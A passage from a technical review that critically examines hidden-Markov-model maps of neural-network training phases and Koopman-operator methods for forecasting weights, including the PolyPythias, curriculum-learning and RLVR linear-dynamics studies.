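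The modular addition coefficients look very much like this. On the routes in the table above, runs pass through only states 1, 2 and 5 before they reach low loss in state 3. If low loss and convergence coincide, then

convergence time / length of run = P̂(1) + P̂(2) + P̂(5).

This would give states 1, 2 and 5 a coefficient of 1 and the other states a coefficient of 0, with time measured in units of the run's length. The reported coefficients are 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95 for states 1, 2 and 5, and −0.15, −0.20 and 0.18 for states 0, 3 and 4. Adding up the time before convergence would therefore account for most of the regression's success. State 2 has a somewhat higher coefficient than state 1, but the difference is small compared with the gap between the two groups.

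Hu and colleagues state that they are not forecasting convergence from earlier checkpoints. A forecast would need shares computed from a period before any run had converged, such as the first 1,500 epochs of modular addition, and a test on seeds not used to fit the HMM or the regression.

The contrast between forked and unforked maps is also less clear than it appears in the table. R² is the fraction of the variation in convergence times that the regression explains, and runs with unforked maps had nearly the same shares, so the regression had little variation in its inputs. In the stabilized version of modular addition, whose map has no fork, the regression still explained half of the variation.

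The sign of a coefficient is also a poor test of whether a state is a detour. The shares of time a run spends in each state add up to 1, so if the regression has an intercept, adding 1 to every coefficient and subtracting 1 from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. The signs are therefore partly a matter of convention. In the altered CIFAR-100 networks, all five coefficients are positive, including 0.28 for the state on the fast route.

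Differences between coefficients can be interpreted. In those networks, the detour state has a coefficient of 1.20, so time spent there instead of on the fast route is associated with later convergence. But the sparse parity detour has a coefficient of 0.77, lower than the 0.98 and 1.13 of the states before and after it, so time spent there instead of in either neighbouring state is associated with earlier convergence, the opposite of what "detour" implies.

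Even a valid comparison would show only that a state and slow convergence occur together. An unlucky set of initial weights might both raise the norms and delay learning, in which case steering the run away from the high-norm state would not help. Hu and colleagues' changes to the networks don't establish whether the state itself slows convergence, because normalization and batch size affect many things besides the route. A direct test would be to change the metrics that define a detour state in runs about to enter it, for instance by rescaling the weights, and compare their convergence with that of unaltered copies.

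A fork also need not affect the speed of training. In the five BERT language-model runs that Hu and colleagues analysed, two runs followed one branch of the map and three followed the other, but the loss fell at about the same rate in all five.

### Hand-picked metrics and the Markov assumption

Hu and colleagues picked the 14 metrics by hand, which they name as a limitation. An HMM can distinguish two training paths only if at least one of its metrics differs between them. Two runs that learn different rules but have similar norms and singular values would share a path on the map. Rescaling hidden units can also change the norms without changing the outputs, so a new state doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned anything.

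Their other main concern is that training may not fit a linear, discrete and Markovian model. Under the Markov assumption, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the run has been in it, so the lengths of stays should vary widely. With a 10% chance of leaving at each checkpoint, for example, the average stay is 10 checkpoints and the standard deviation is 9.5. The CIFAR-100 runs don't fit this pattern, because the share of time spent in each state was almost identical from run to run. A Markov model can still label their checkpoints sensibly, but runs simulated from it would vary far more than the real ones.

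Hu and colleagues suggest an autoregressive HMM as a possible next step, in which each state has its own rule for predicting the next measurements from the previous ones. A single state can therefore cover a stretch of steady drift. Fitting both kinds of HMM to the CIFAR-100 runs would test whether their five states are more than segments of a smooth curve.

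## Hidden-state maps of language-model pretraining

Training a language model dozens of times is expensive, and Hu and colleagues had only five BERT runs. Van der Wal and colleagues had fifty Pythia runs in PolyPythias, ten at each of five sizes. They fitted a separate HMM to the weight statistics of each size, and 48 of the 50 runs followed a linear path through the states of their HMM.

### Fifty runs and five states

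To make the maps comparable, van der Wal and colleagues used five states at every model size, which was close to the best number according to BIC. The table gives the average step, in thousands, at which runs changed state, along with the spread across seeds. The last column gives the R² of a regression that relates the time spent in each state to the model's final accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Parameters | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth | R² |
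|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 | 0.64 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 | 0.99 |

The paper's text puts the first transition around step 1,000 and the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but in its table no second transition comes before step 18,000. The closing discussion places the second and third transitions in a learning phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which fits the table.

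Van der Wal and colleagues also attribute the large spread at 410 million parameters to two outlier runs, but their table excludes those runs from the transition times. The other eight runs must therefore have differed considerably from one another, which the paper does not explain.

All 40 runs at the four smaller sizes had linear maps. But if one run in 20 took a different route, there would still be about a 13% chance of not seeing it in 40 runs.

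### The two runs with loss spikes

The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Their training loss had sudden spikes, and they were the only runs whose final accuracy on any of the four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

The eight ordinary runs went through states 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. The two outliers entered state 2 early, skipped state 3 and later returned to a state they had already left. Van der Wal and colleagues call this return a "fork". So far, we have used "fork" to mean a point where runs that shared a path separate. In that sense, the fork is at state 2, where the outliers go to state 4 and the others go to state 3.

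The outliers diverged from the common path well before their benchmark scores fell. As they moved from state 2 to state 4, the variance of their singular values rose by 1.71 standard deviations. It then fell by 2.99 and 2.21 standard deviations at two later transitions, as performance dropped. A few directions seem to have come to dominate the weight matrices and then abruptly lost that dominance.

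The standardization, as van der Wal and colleagues describe it, makes the missing transition to state 3 harder to interpret. At each checkpoint, they rescale every statistic to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across seeds. Taken literally, this makes a run's value depend on the other nine runs' values at the same step. If two runs jump together to a high value, they score 2 and the other eight score −0.5, even if those eight have not moved.

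When the ordinary runs entered state 3, their L₂ norm fell by 0.42, their median bias by 0.44 and the variance of their weights by 0.50. The outliers' departure alone could produce falls of that size if van der Wal and colleagues standardized the statistics separately at each checkpoint. If they standardized over all checkpoints together, the falls are real changes in the ordinary runs. Plots of the raw statistics would show which explanation is correct.

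### An R² of 0.99 from ten runs

With five states, each regression uses four independent shares of time to predict only ten scores. Four unrelated predictors would give an average R² of 0.44 by chance. The values of 0.41 and 0.03 are below that, and even 0.75 is not significant at the 5% level. Van der Wal and colleagues treat only the map for the 410-million-parameter model as predictive.

The regression's R² of 0.99 comes almost entirely from two outliers, seeds 3 and 4. Its predicted scores, which the paper labels as coefficients, are −0.57 for seed 3, −2.80 for seed 4, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the eight ordinary runs. Replacing the eight ordinary predictions with their average would remove only 0.3% of the variation across all ten. The map distinguishes the two failed runs from the eight normal ones, but there is no evidence that it can rank the normal ones.

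Van der Wal and colleagues also used HMMs trained on the smaller models to label the checkpoints of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, then fitted a regression to those runs' final scores. R² was 0.97 with the 31-million and 70-million HMMs and 0.96 with the 160-million one. With the 14-million HMM it was only 0.18, and the predicted score for the worst run was a mild −0.21. They call the labelling "zero-shot" because they trained the HMMs without any large models. However, they fitted the regression to the same runs whose scores it predicted. The experiment therefore shows that states learned from small models can pick out the failed large runs, but it does not test a forecast for a new one.

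The maps also did not give early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict reliably, and by then the ordinary runs had typically entered their last state. The early departure from the common path is visible in hindsight, partly because an HMM normally labels a checkpoint using later measurements as well as earlier ones. A fair test would label a new run during training, using only the checkpoints available so far. It would also need more than two failures and a comparison with watching the training loss for spikes.

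### Changing the order of the data

If the states mark stages of learning, the order of the training data might change them. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* tested this with Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. All runs used the same 2,048-token samples, either in random order or sorted from low to high by one of three scores:

- the average age at which people learn the words in the sample
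- the average frequency of its words in everyday English
- the variety of its verbs, calculated as the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs.

Sorting by frequency puts samples with rare words first. This order may still suit a curriculum, because the low-scoring samples include a lot of code and structured data, which the models predict easily. All three scores correlated with the loss on a sample, at 0.62 to 0.76.

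The study fitted one HMM to the 14-million-parameter runs under all four orders. Of the models tested, with 1 to 20 states, the five-state model scored best on both BIC and a related measure, the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The runs shared the same states and transitions, but those on data sorted by frequency stayed longer in the phase labelled P2, while those on data sorted by age of acquisition or verb variety stayed longer in P3. The study concludes that data order changes how long a model spends in each phase and which data it sees there, but doesn't create new phases.

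That conclusion holds for the 14 weight statistics, which describe a model coarsely. Runs with the same map learned noticeably different things. In one grammar test, the model must prefer a correct sentence with a superlative quantifier such as "at least" to an incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. The 14-million-parameter model trained in random order scored 62%, and the three trained in sorted order scored 26–36%. Late in training, the small random-order models also developed a few dominant directions in their output matrix while their loss got worse. This largely did not happen in the sorted models. The HMM's metrics average over all the weight matrices, so a change in one can easily disappear.

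The cause of the different times spent in each phase is also uncertain. Sorting by any of the scores changes the sources of the text as well as its difficulty, because GitHub code scores low on all three and web pages tend to score high on frequency and verb variety. Sorting within each source would separate the effect of difficulty from that of source.

The study trained one 31-million-parameter model on data sorted by verb variety in reverse order. Its accuracy was lower than with the original order for most of training. A training map of that run would be a stronger test of the shared phases than the existing comparison, because the run used the same data in the opposite order.

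### Phases or slices of a drift

Like the CIFAR-100 and MNIST maps, these linear maps could be slices of a steady drift. An HMM fits such a drift best when the slices are about equally long, because a long slice leaves many measurements far from its average. The PolyPythias transition times look close to this equal spacing. The comparison in the table uses the observed first transition and divides the rest of the run into four equal parts.

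| Parameters | Observed later transitions (thousands of steps) | Equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 38, 72, 108 | 40, 74, 109 |
| 31 million | 42, 69, 104 | 41, 75, 109 |
| 70 million | 28, 58, 94 | 40, 75, 109 |
| 160 million | 18, 61, 100 | 37, 73, 108 |
| 410 million | 35, 73, 114 | 49, 81, 112 |

At 14 million parameters, every transition is within 2,000 steps of where an equal division of the run would put it. In the larger models most transitions come earlier, as expected if the weights drift fastest early on. The learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. If the drift slowed in proportion, slices of equal drift in the 70-million-parameter runs would end near steps 25,000, 46,000 and 73,000. The observed transitions fall between these steps and those of the equal division. A drift that slows somewhat less than the learning rate would therefore explain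 them without any phases.

A smooth drift could also explain the agreement between seeds. All runs of one size share an architecture and a learning-rate schedule, so the drift would have nearly the same shape in each.

Choosing five states with BIC doesn't help either, because BIC can select too many states when the data break the HMM's assumptions. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated series with two true states and used BIC to choose between models with two to five. When the data met the assumptions, BIC selected two states every time. When measurements within a state stayed correlated from one moment to the next, it selected three in 95 of 100 series. When the lengths of stays in a state broke the Markov assumption, it selected three in all 100. Training runs break both assumptions, because neighbouring checkpoints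 have very similar weights and the lengths of stays hardly vary between seeds. AIC is no better as a check, since it selected the right number in only 37 of 100 series even when the assumptions held.

In both of those tests, Pohle and colleagues found that a third criterion, the integrated completed likelihood, always chose two states. It penalizes models that leave the state of many observations uncertain. The criterion is unlikely to help with a slow drift, because only the few checkpoints near each boundary are uncertain, so the extra penalty is small.

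Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain activity that seems to ramp up before an action. Each trial might contain a gradual ramp or a single step that comes at a different time in each trial, and the average over trials looks the same either way. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* compared the two possibilities directly and classified about half the trials as ramps and half as steps. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* takes a more flexible approach by estimating the landscape on which the activity moves. A constant slope produces a ramp, and barriers produce jumps.

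Plotting the metrics within each hidden state is the simplest way to check whether the state is a real plateau or part of a linear drift in the training run. In a plateau, the metrics scatter around the state's average with no trend, whereas in a drift they climb from about 1.7 standard deviations below the average to 1.7 above it, and the same pattern repeats around the next state's average.

Changing the number of states provides another check. If the 14-million-parameter runs drift steadily after step 5,000, using six states instead of five should move the later transitions from about steps 40,000, 74,000 and 109,000 to about 33,000, 60,000, 88,000 and 115,000. A transition marking a real change at step 72,000 would stay there, even if the HMM were fitted to only the first 100,000 steps. Transitions that merely divide a steady drift would move earlier in that shorter fit.

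The most direct control is an artificial run without phases. One can draw a smooth curve through each metric, add noise that matches the real jitter, and fit the same HMM. If it places transitions at similar steps, the real map is not evidence of phases. One can also compare the HMM with a model of continuous drift on held-out seeds. The drift model should be allowed to slow down over time, because otherwise the HMM could fit better only because it can follow a curve.

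### Phases in what the models predict

Real phases should also be visible in something other than the weights. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for them in the predictions of the same PolyPythias runs and several other families of models. At each checkpoint, they related the log-probability that a model gave to a word to three simple quantities:

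- how common the word is
- its 5-gram probability, meaning how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text
- how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

The regression weights of these quantities changed in a consistent order over three phases. In the first phase, the influence of word frequency rose sharply from about zero to a peak, at which the three quantities explained 86–98% of the variance. In the second, the influence of frequency fell while that of the 5-gram probability rose. In the third, both levelled off. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in two non-transformer architectures. Unlike the boundary of an HMM state, the peak in the influence of frequency is a turning point in the data, so it doesn't depend on how many phases the analyst allows.

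The early changes are very fast. The three quantities explained at least half of the variance at every checkpoint after step 128 in the models with 14 million parameters, and after step 32 in those with 70 million or more. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) date a related sequence of changes by measuring how much predictions differ across five of the ten seeds. Until about step 16, the predictions are nearly uniform. Between steps 16 and 256, the seeds become more alike as they learn word frequencies. They diverge until about step 2,000 as they begin to use context, then slowly become more alike again.

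These boundaries do not match the HMM's. The behavioural changes are nearly over by step 2,000, when the earliest HMM transition occurs, and the last three HMM transitions fall within the final period of slow change. The only close match is in the 160-million-parameter models, where all ten seeds left the first state at step 2,000. But the learning rate also finishes its initial rise at about that time, which could affect both the weights and the predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this rise might produce artifacts in their own phases.

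The mismatch is partly due to the choice of checkpoints. Only four of the 154 checkpoints in each run fall in the period from just after step 16 to step 256. Ten seeds therefore provide 40 observations of that period, too few to estimate a state's covariance matrix, which has 105 separate entries. Both behavioural studies used checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals, with none between steps 64,000 and 128,000, so they could have missed a brief change near the HMM's third or fourth transition. Fitting the HMM and measuring behaviour on the same dense checkpoints would allow a fair comparison.

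A map with a single path can also leave out much of how training runs differ in their predictions. All seeds of the smallest models pass through the same five states, but Fehlauer and colleagues report that their predictions differ about as much at the end of training as at the start. For rare words, the predictions differ more at the end.

Van der Wal and colleagues suggest looking for links between the HMM's transitions and the formation of circuits such as induction heads. They point out that the early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to reveal such links. If every run changes state at the same step, one can't test whether runs that form induction heads late also change state late. An experimenter would have to delay the formation of the heads and see whether the transition also happened later.

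## Koopman operators and the linear prediction of weights

Unlike a hidden Markov model, a Koopman model forecasts the next set of weights. It tracks functions of the weights whose values evolve linearly, even though the weights themselves may not. A linear rule is easy to fit and takes little compute to run forward, so several groups have tried to replace part of training with such a forecast.

### Linear rules for nonlinear training

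One training step is a map T from weights to weights, wₜ₊₁ = T(wₜ). Let g be any function of the weights, such as the loss or the value of a single weight. In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman introduced an operator U that turns g into a new function, the value g will have one step later:

(Ug)(w) = g(T(w))

U is linear even when T is not, because the later value of g + h is the later value of g plus the later value of h. However, U acts on the space of all functions of the weights, which is infinite-dimensional.

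An eigenfunction φ is a function that U merely multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue λ, so φ(wₜ) = λᵗφ(w₀). It shrinks if |λ| is below 1, grows if |λ| is above 1 and stays constant if λ is 1. If the weights are a combination of eigenfunctions,

wₜ = Σₖ λₖᵗ φₖ(w₀) **m**ₖ,

each vector **m**ₖ is a Koopman mode, the direction in which the kth eigenfunction moves the weights.

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is the simplest case. For example, the loss L = (w₁² + 9w₂²)/2 has curvatures of 1 and 9. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w₁ by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 and w₂ by 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.1. Each weight is therefore an eigenfunction, and its mode is the corresponding axis.

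| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.0000000001 | 0.06 |

After ten steps, only the slow mode is left. The loss is a sum of two other eigenfunctions, w₁²/2 and 9w₂²/2, with eigenvalues of 0.81 and 0.01. Tracking the loss therefore gives different eigenvalues from tracking the weights.

The loss L = w⁴/4 is harder. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent follows dw/dt = −w³. Starting from w = 1, the weight is 1/√(1 + 2t), which is 1/3 at time 4 and 1/5 at time 12. An exponential fitted to the first interval shrinks by a factor of 3 every 4 units of time, so it predicts 1/27 at time 12. This is too small because the loss becomes flatter near zero and the weight slows down. But 1/w² grows by exactly 2 per unit of time, from 1 at time 0 to 9 at time 4 and 25 at time 12. Tracking 1/w² together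 with the constant function 1 therefore gives a linear rule that predicts the weight exactly.

### Fitting the operator to checkpoints

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates the operator from recorded snapshots. The analyst puts the values of the chosen functions at steps 1 to n − 1 in the columns of a matrix F, and their values one step later in F′. The estimate is the matrix A that makes AF as close as possible to F′:

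A = F′F⁺,

where F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F. The eigenvalues of A estimate the Koopman eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors estimate the modes. In the quadratic example, the weights at steps 0, 1 and 2 are enough to recover 0.9 and 0.1. From steps 10, 11 and 12, recorded to six decimal places, DMD would find only 0.9.

A close fit to the snapshots is no evidence that the rule is right. If there are more weights than snapshots and the snapshots are linearly independent, some matrix A reproduces every recorded step exactly, whatever path the weights took. For a random walk whose steps are all perpendicular, DMD fits the recorded steps exactly and then forecasts that the weights will stay at their last position. The rule has to be tested by forecasting steps that were not used in the fit.

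To make the fit less sensitive to noise, the analyst keeps only the r directions in which the snapshots are largest and fits the linear map within them. This truncation also removes any mode that is still small, including one that is about to grow.

The choice of functions matters more. Extended DMD adds functions such as squares and pairwise products of the weights, but a network with a million weights has 500 billion of them. *Koopman operator theory*, a 2026 survey, covers methods in which another neural network learns the functions. Most studies of training use only the weights, which amounts to assuming that wₜ₊₁ = Awₜ. This assumption can be accurate if a few eigenfunctions account for the weights, but the w⁴ example shows how it can fail.

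Knowing something about the path in advance helps in predicting weights. *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026) uses periodic functions to forecast the weights of a classifier whose data change periodically. On one dataset, the forecast weights reached 99.65% accuracy, nearly the same as retraining, while accuracy with unchanged weights fell to 50–61% across three datasets. These paths run from one retrained classifier to the next, so their regularity comes from the data and may not appear within a single training run.

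### Koopman training

In *Dynamical Systems and Neural Networks*, Dogra (2020) proposed fitting a Koopman operator to part of a training run and using it instead of further training steps. He called this Koopman training and expected it to work best once the weights were close to a fixed point.

Dogra and Redman (2020), in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*, tested the idea on two small networks. The first, with 152 weights and biases, solved differential equations. They recorded its training from step 35,000 to step 45,000 of a 60,000-step run and forecast from there. The second, with 16,750 weights and biases, classified MNIST digits. They recorded three epochs of its training and forecast the next two. They trained 25 copies for each row of the table. "Progress" is the number of ordinary training steps needed to reach the same loss as the forecast, divided by the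 number of forecast steps.

| Task and optimizer | Runs in which the forecast lowered the loss | Median progress | Median speed-up over the forecast steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equations, Adam | 84% | 0.85 | 98× |
| Differential equations, Adagrad | 92% | 1.00 | 132× |
| Differential equations, Adadelta | 100% | 1.00 | 141× |
| MNIST, Adadelta | 100% | 0.97 | 15× |

The speed-ups apply only to the steps that the forecast replaced. In the MNIST experiment, five epochs of ordinary training came before the forecast, so even a forecast that took no time would have shortened the seven-epoch run by less than 30%.

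The forecasts of individual weights were also accurate. In the ten Adadelta runs with the smallest errors, the median error was 0.44% of the distance the weight had moved. But Dogra and Redman note that these weights were moving in nearly straight lines by then, so linear extrapolation would probably have done well too. The MNIST result is better evidence for the method because the weights followed curved paths, although the forecast captured their general trend rather than every fluctuation.

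Fitting one operator to a whole network takes too much computation. For a network with n layers of n units, and therefore about n³ weights, Dogra and Redman estimate how much computation different ways of dividing it up require. In their estimates, k is the number of snapshots and j is the batch size.

| One operator for each | Cost of fitting | Cost per forecast step |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | kn³ | n³ |
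| Unit's incoming weights | kn⁴ or n⁵, whichever is larger | n⁴ |
| Layer | kn⁵ or n⁷ | n⁵ |
| Whole network | kn⁶ or n⁹ | n⁶ |

A training step takes at least jn³ operations, so forecasting unit by unit saves arithmetic only if the batch size is larger than the network's width. For MNIST, Dogra and Redman split the 785 numbers feeding each first-layer unit into five groups of 157. A forecast step then takes about 157 multiplications per weight, while a training step on a batch of 64 takes about 128. The 15-fold speed-up therefore probably came from avoiding overheads such as loading data, which matter less in large networks.

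In *Accelerating training in artificial neural networks with dynamic mode decomposition*, Tano, Portwood and Ragusa (2020) alternated between training a network and forecasting its weights. The network had about 2.9 million weights and predicted a pollutant's concentration at 2,670 points. After every 14 training steps, they fitted DMD to each layer separately and used it to predict the weights 55 steps ahead. Over 3,000 epochs, this reduced both training and test error about 100-fold compared with ordinary training.

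The run also took 1.41 times as long, partly because the program copied the weights in and out of the network. The experiment therefore improved accuracy per training step but did not show how much time the method would save. The jumps helped most at the start and less once the error was small. Jumping too far raised the error, however many snapshots the fit used. A comparison with ordinary training at several learning rates would help, because a long jump along the recent path acts much like a larger step size.

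### Eigenvalues as a sign of convergence

Eigenvalues can be used to compare training runs or judge when one has settled, even without forecasting the weights. Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020), in *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 1,000 epochs and applied DMD to the first 50, 100 and 500 sets of weights. When they included more epochs, important eigenvalues appeared near 1, which they interpret as a sign that training was approaching a fixed point and could stop. The slowest decaying mode determines how quickly the weights converge. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 takes 22 epochs to shrink tenfold, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.99 takes 229.

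However, an eigenvalue of 1 is weak evidence of convergence, since the perpendicular random walk and a straight drift that never stops also have one. DMD of uncentred weights will usually find an eigenvalue near 1 simply because most of each weight's value carries over from one epoch to the next.

Manojlović and colleagues also used the modes to prune the network. They rebuilt the weights from the mode with eigenvalue 1 and any modes with larger coefficients, then fixed every weight below a threshold at zero. After further training, networks with about 75% of their weights at zero matched or beat the originals. The rebuilt weights are roughly a smoothed copy of the real ones, so the method may do much the same as removing the smallest weights. The experiment didn't measure whether pruning saved time.

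### Correlation modes

*The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training* (2022) reported that DMD modelled training poorly and introduced an alternative, correlation mode decomposition (CMD). Brokman, Betser and Turjeman (2023), in *Enhancing Neural Training via a Correlated Dynamics Model*, developed it further. CMD groups weights whose values rise and fall together and picks one reference weight w_ref for each group. It then approximates every other weight in the group as

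wᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ w_ref(t) + bᵢ.

If the reference weight takes the values 0, 1 and 3 while another weight takes the values 5, 3 and −1, the second weight is exactly a times the reference plus b, with a = −2 and b = 5. The reference weight's trajectory can have any shape, whereas a DMD mode must grow or decay exponentially, oscillate, or do both.

Brokman and colleagues usually needed ten groups or fewer, but the model is less compact than it sounds because it still stores two coefficients for every weight. The small number of groups is also less surprising given that independent random walks are often strongly correlated by chance; the correlation between two long walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49. A useful control would be to count the groups needed for matched random walks.

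Replacing the trained weights with their CMD approximations raised the accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 92.4%. Two standard methods of averaging weights over time reached 92.2% and 92.3%, so most of the gain probably came from smoothing. A more distinctive use of CMD was in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a network and exchange weights. Once a weight's coefficients had settled, the devices could calculate it from its reference weight instead of sending it. This cut the data exchanged to 48% of the original amount without reducing accuracy.

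CMD cannot forecast on its own because it has no rule for the next value of a reference weight. Training only the reference weights after a warm-up period didn't work, so Brokman and colleagues gradually fixed the relationships between weights while continuing ordinary training for the others.

### Forecasts for language models

Wang, Tang and Qi tested dynamic mode decomposition on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Their forecasts are combinations of recent updates, so they cannot predict movement outside the span of those updates. If R is the length of the future movement's component orthogonal to that span, divided by the movement's total length, then the cosine between the forecast and the real movement is at most √(1 − R²), which is 0.44 for R = 0.9.

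Most weight matrices were largely unpredictable as a whole. Across the Pythia and image-classifier experiments, only about 6% of the measurements on small groups of weights had an R more than 0.3 below the value for random directions, and which groups these were usually changed over time. Biases and normalization weights were easier to predict than the large matrices in all 32 runs that Wang, Tang and Qi compared.

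In the large matrices of the 70-million-parameter model, the direction of a weight's last update soon predicted its later direction less accurately than chance. A weight that had just risen was slightly more likely to fall over the next five checkpoints, or 5,000 steps. Random jitter around a slowly moving average would produce this pattern, since a weight that has just jumped up tends to come back down.

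Linear forecasts have worked much better in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later stage of training in which a language model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to the path of each weight. Over 70% of the weights in their main experiment had an R² above 0.7, and the values clustered around 0.8. The pattern held across several training algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, the median R² was 0.43.

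A straight line fitted to a one-dimensional random walk has an average R² of about 0.44. By this measure, the fine-tuning runs were no straighter than random walks, while the RLVR runs clearly were. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR's noisy rewards, which leave only the most frequent patterns strong enough to learn. As a test, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning, and the median R² rose to 0.58 before falling again at higher noise levels. Noise alone would have moved the median towards 0.44, so the rise supports their explanation. Their theorem gives the explanation less support because it assumes that the weights move very little, and their experiments led them to reject small movement as the main cause.

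The forecasts are stronger evidence than the fits. Extending the line through steps 0 and 300 improved results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, up to about step 900, after which they declined. Wang, Liu and colleagues then alternated 20 real steps with 100 forecast ones. After 180 real steps, the model scored above 38%, which took ordinary training 1,100 steps. Those nine cycles contain 1,080 steps, so forecast steps were about as effective as real ones. The speedup was smaller for a higher target. To reach 40%, they used a more cautious schedule with equal numbers of real and forecast steps, which needed 900 real steps and was 1.6 times faster than ordinary training.

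*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reduces the path of each weight matrix to a single direction. The position along that direction grew almost linearly with the training step, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. This fit is less impressive than it looks because the first component of a random walk follows half a cosine, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.986, or 0.958 without centring. A model rebuilt from only these directions kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics, which is more informative than the linear fit.

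### Where linear forecasts fail

Early training is hard to predict with a linear model because many modes are active and the gradients are changing. Dogra and Redman warn that their operators may be inadequate near initialization, and in their differential-equation experiment they began recording only after more than half of the run had passed. To justify a linear model later in training, they cite a theorem about motion near a fixed point. The theorem requires small displacements from the fixed point to shrink or grow exponentially in every direction, so it does not apply to the minimum of w⁴. It also does not apply to networks with a continuous symmetry, such as the rescaling of hidden units, because displacements along the symmetry neither shrink nor grow.

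The training rule can also change. Brokman and colleagues point out that random crops and flips give the network different data in every epoch, so no single operator describes all the steps. In their CIFAR-10 test with crops and flips, DMD failed whether they kept 10, 50 or 90 dimensions. Random data do not always cause failure, since the MNIST forecasts worked with random batches. DMD also failed on ResNet18 without crops or flips.

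Changing the learning rate alters the average motion too. In the quadratic example, halving the step size to 0.05 changes the slow factor from 0.9 to 0.95. Over the next 20 steps, the old rule predicts that w₁ will shrink to 12% of its value, but it shrinks to 36%. Raising the step size to 0.25 is worse, because the factor for w₂ becomes −1.25. If this happens after step 10, when w₂ is 0.0000000001, w₂ alternates in sign and grows, reaching a magnitude of about 0.5 after another 100 steps. A forecast that had discarded the fast mode would miss this growth.

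Sudden transitions are a problem even when the rule stays the same. Suppose a weight w starts at 0.001 and follows dw/dt = w(1 − w), as the strength of a connection in a two-layer linear network can. It grows almost exponentially while small, then levels off at 1. An exponential fitted to the early growth predicts a value of 22 at time 10, but the real value is 0.96. The function w/(1 − w) does grow exponentially throughout, but choosing it requires knowing where the weight will level off.

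## Comparing training runs by their Koopman eigenvalues

Koopman eigenvalues give the growth or decay rate of each mode, so comparing them might show whether two training runs follow the same dynamics, even when their weights and losses look different. Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) proposed such a test in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*. They wanted a method that was more detailed than comparing loss curves and didn't depend on the order of the hidden units.

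### One motion in two coordinate systems

Suppose one run follows the map T₁ from each set of weights to the next, and another follows T₂. The maps are topologically conjugate if a continuous, reversible change of coordinates h turns one motion into the other:

h(T₁(w)) = T₂(h(w))

For example, let a positive number x shrink to 0.9x at each step. Its logarithm u = log x then falls by about 0.105 each time. A plot of x levels off and a plot of u is a straight line, but both describe the same motion.

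Conjugate maps share eigenvalues, as Mezić (2017) explains in *Koopman Operator Spectrum and Data Analysis*. If φ is an eigenfunction of the second map with eigenvalue λ, then

φ(h(T₁(w))) = φ(T₂(h(w))) = λ φ(h(w)),

so φ(h(w)) is an eigenfunction of the first map with the same eigenvalue. In the example, eᵘ and x are the matching eigenfunctions, and both have the eigenvalue 0.9.

Runs with the same eigenvalues can have very different loss curves. On the quadratic loss with curvatures of 1 and 9, one step of size 0.1 lowers the loss by 19% from (1, 0.01) and by 99% from (0.01, 1). Conversely, halving a small step size changes the eigenvalues and slows the run, but barely changes its path. Mao and colleagues compare image classifiers at equal progress, so their comparison would not show that difference in speed.

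### When equal eigenvalues imply the same dynamics

Redman and colleagues state that two maps, each converging to a stable fixed point, are topologically conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues are the same. This needs further conditions. For example, the maps w → 0.9w and v → 0.5v are topologically conjugate through v = sign(w)|w|^6.58, because 0.9^6.58 ≈ 0.5. If any continuous eigenfunction counts, their eigenvalues agree only because both sets contain every number between 0 and 1. The values 0.9 and 0.5 distinguish the maps only if the eigenfunctions must be smooth and the change of coordinates must be smooth in both directions. Comparing eigenvalues is therefore a test of smooth conjugacy, which is stricter than topological conjugacy.

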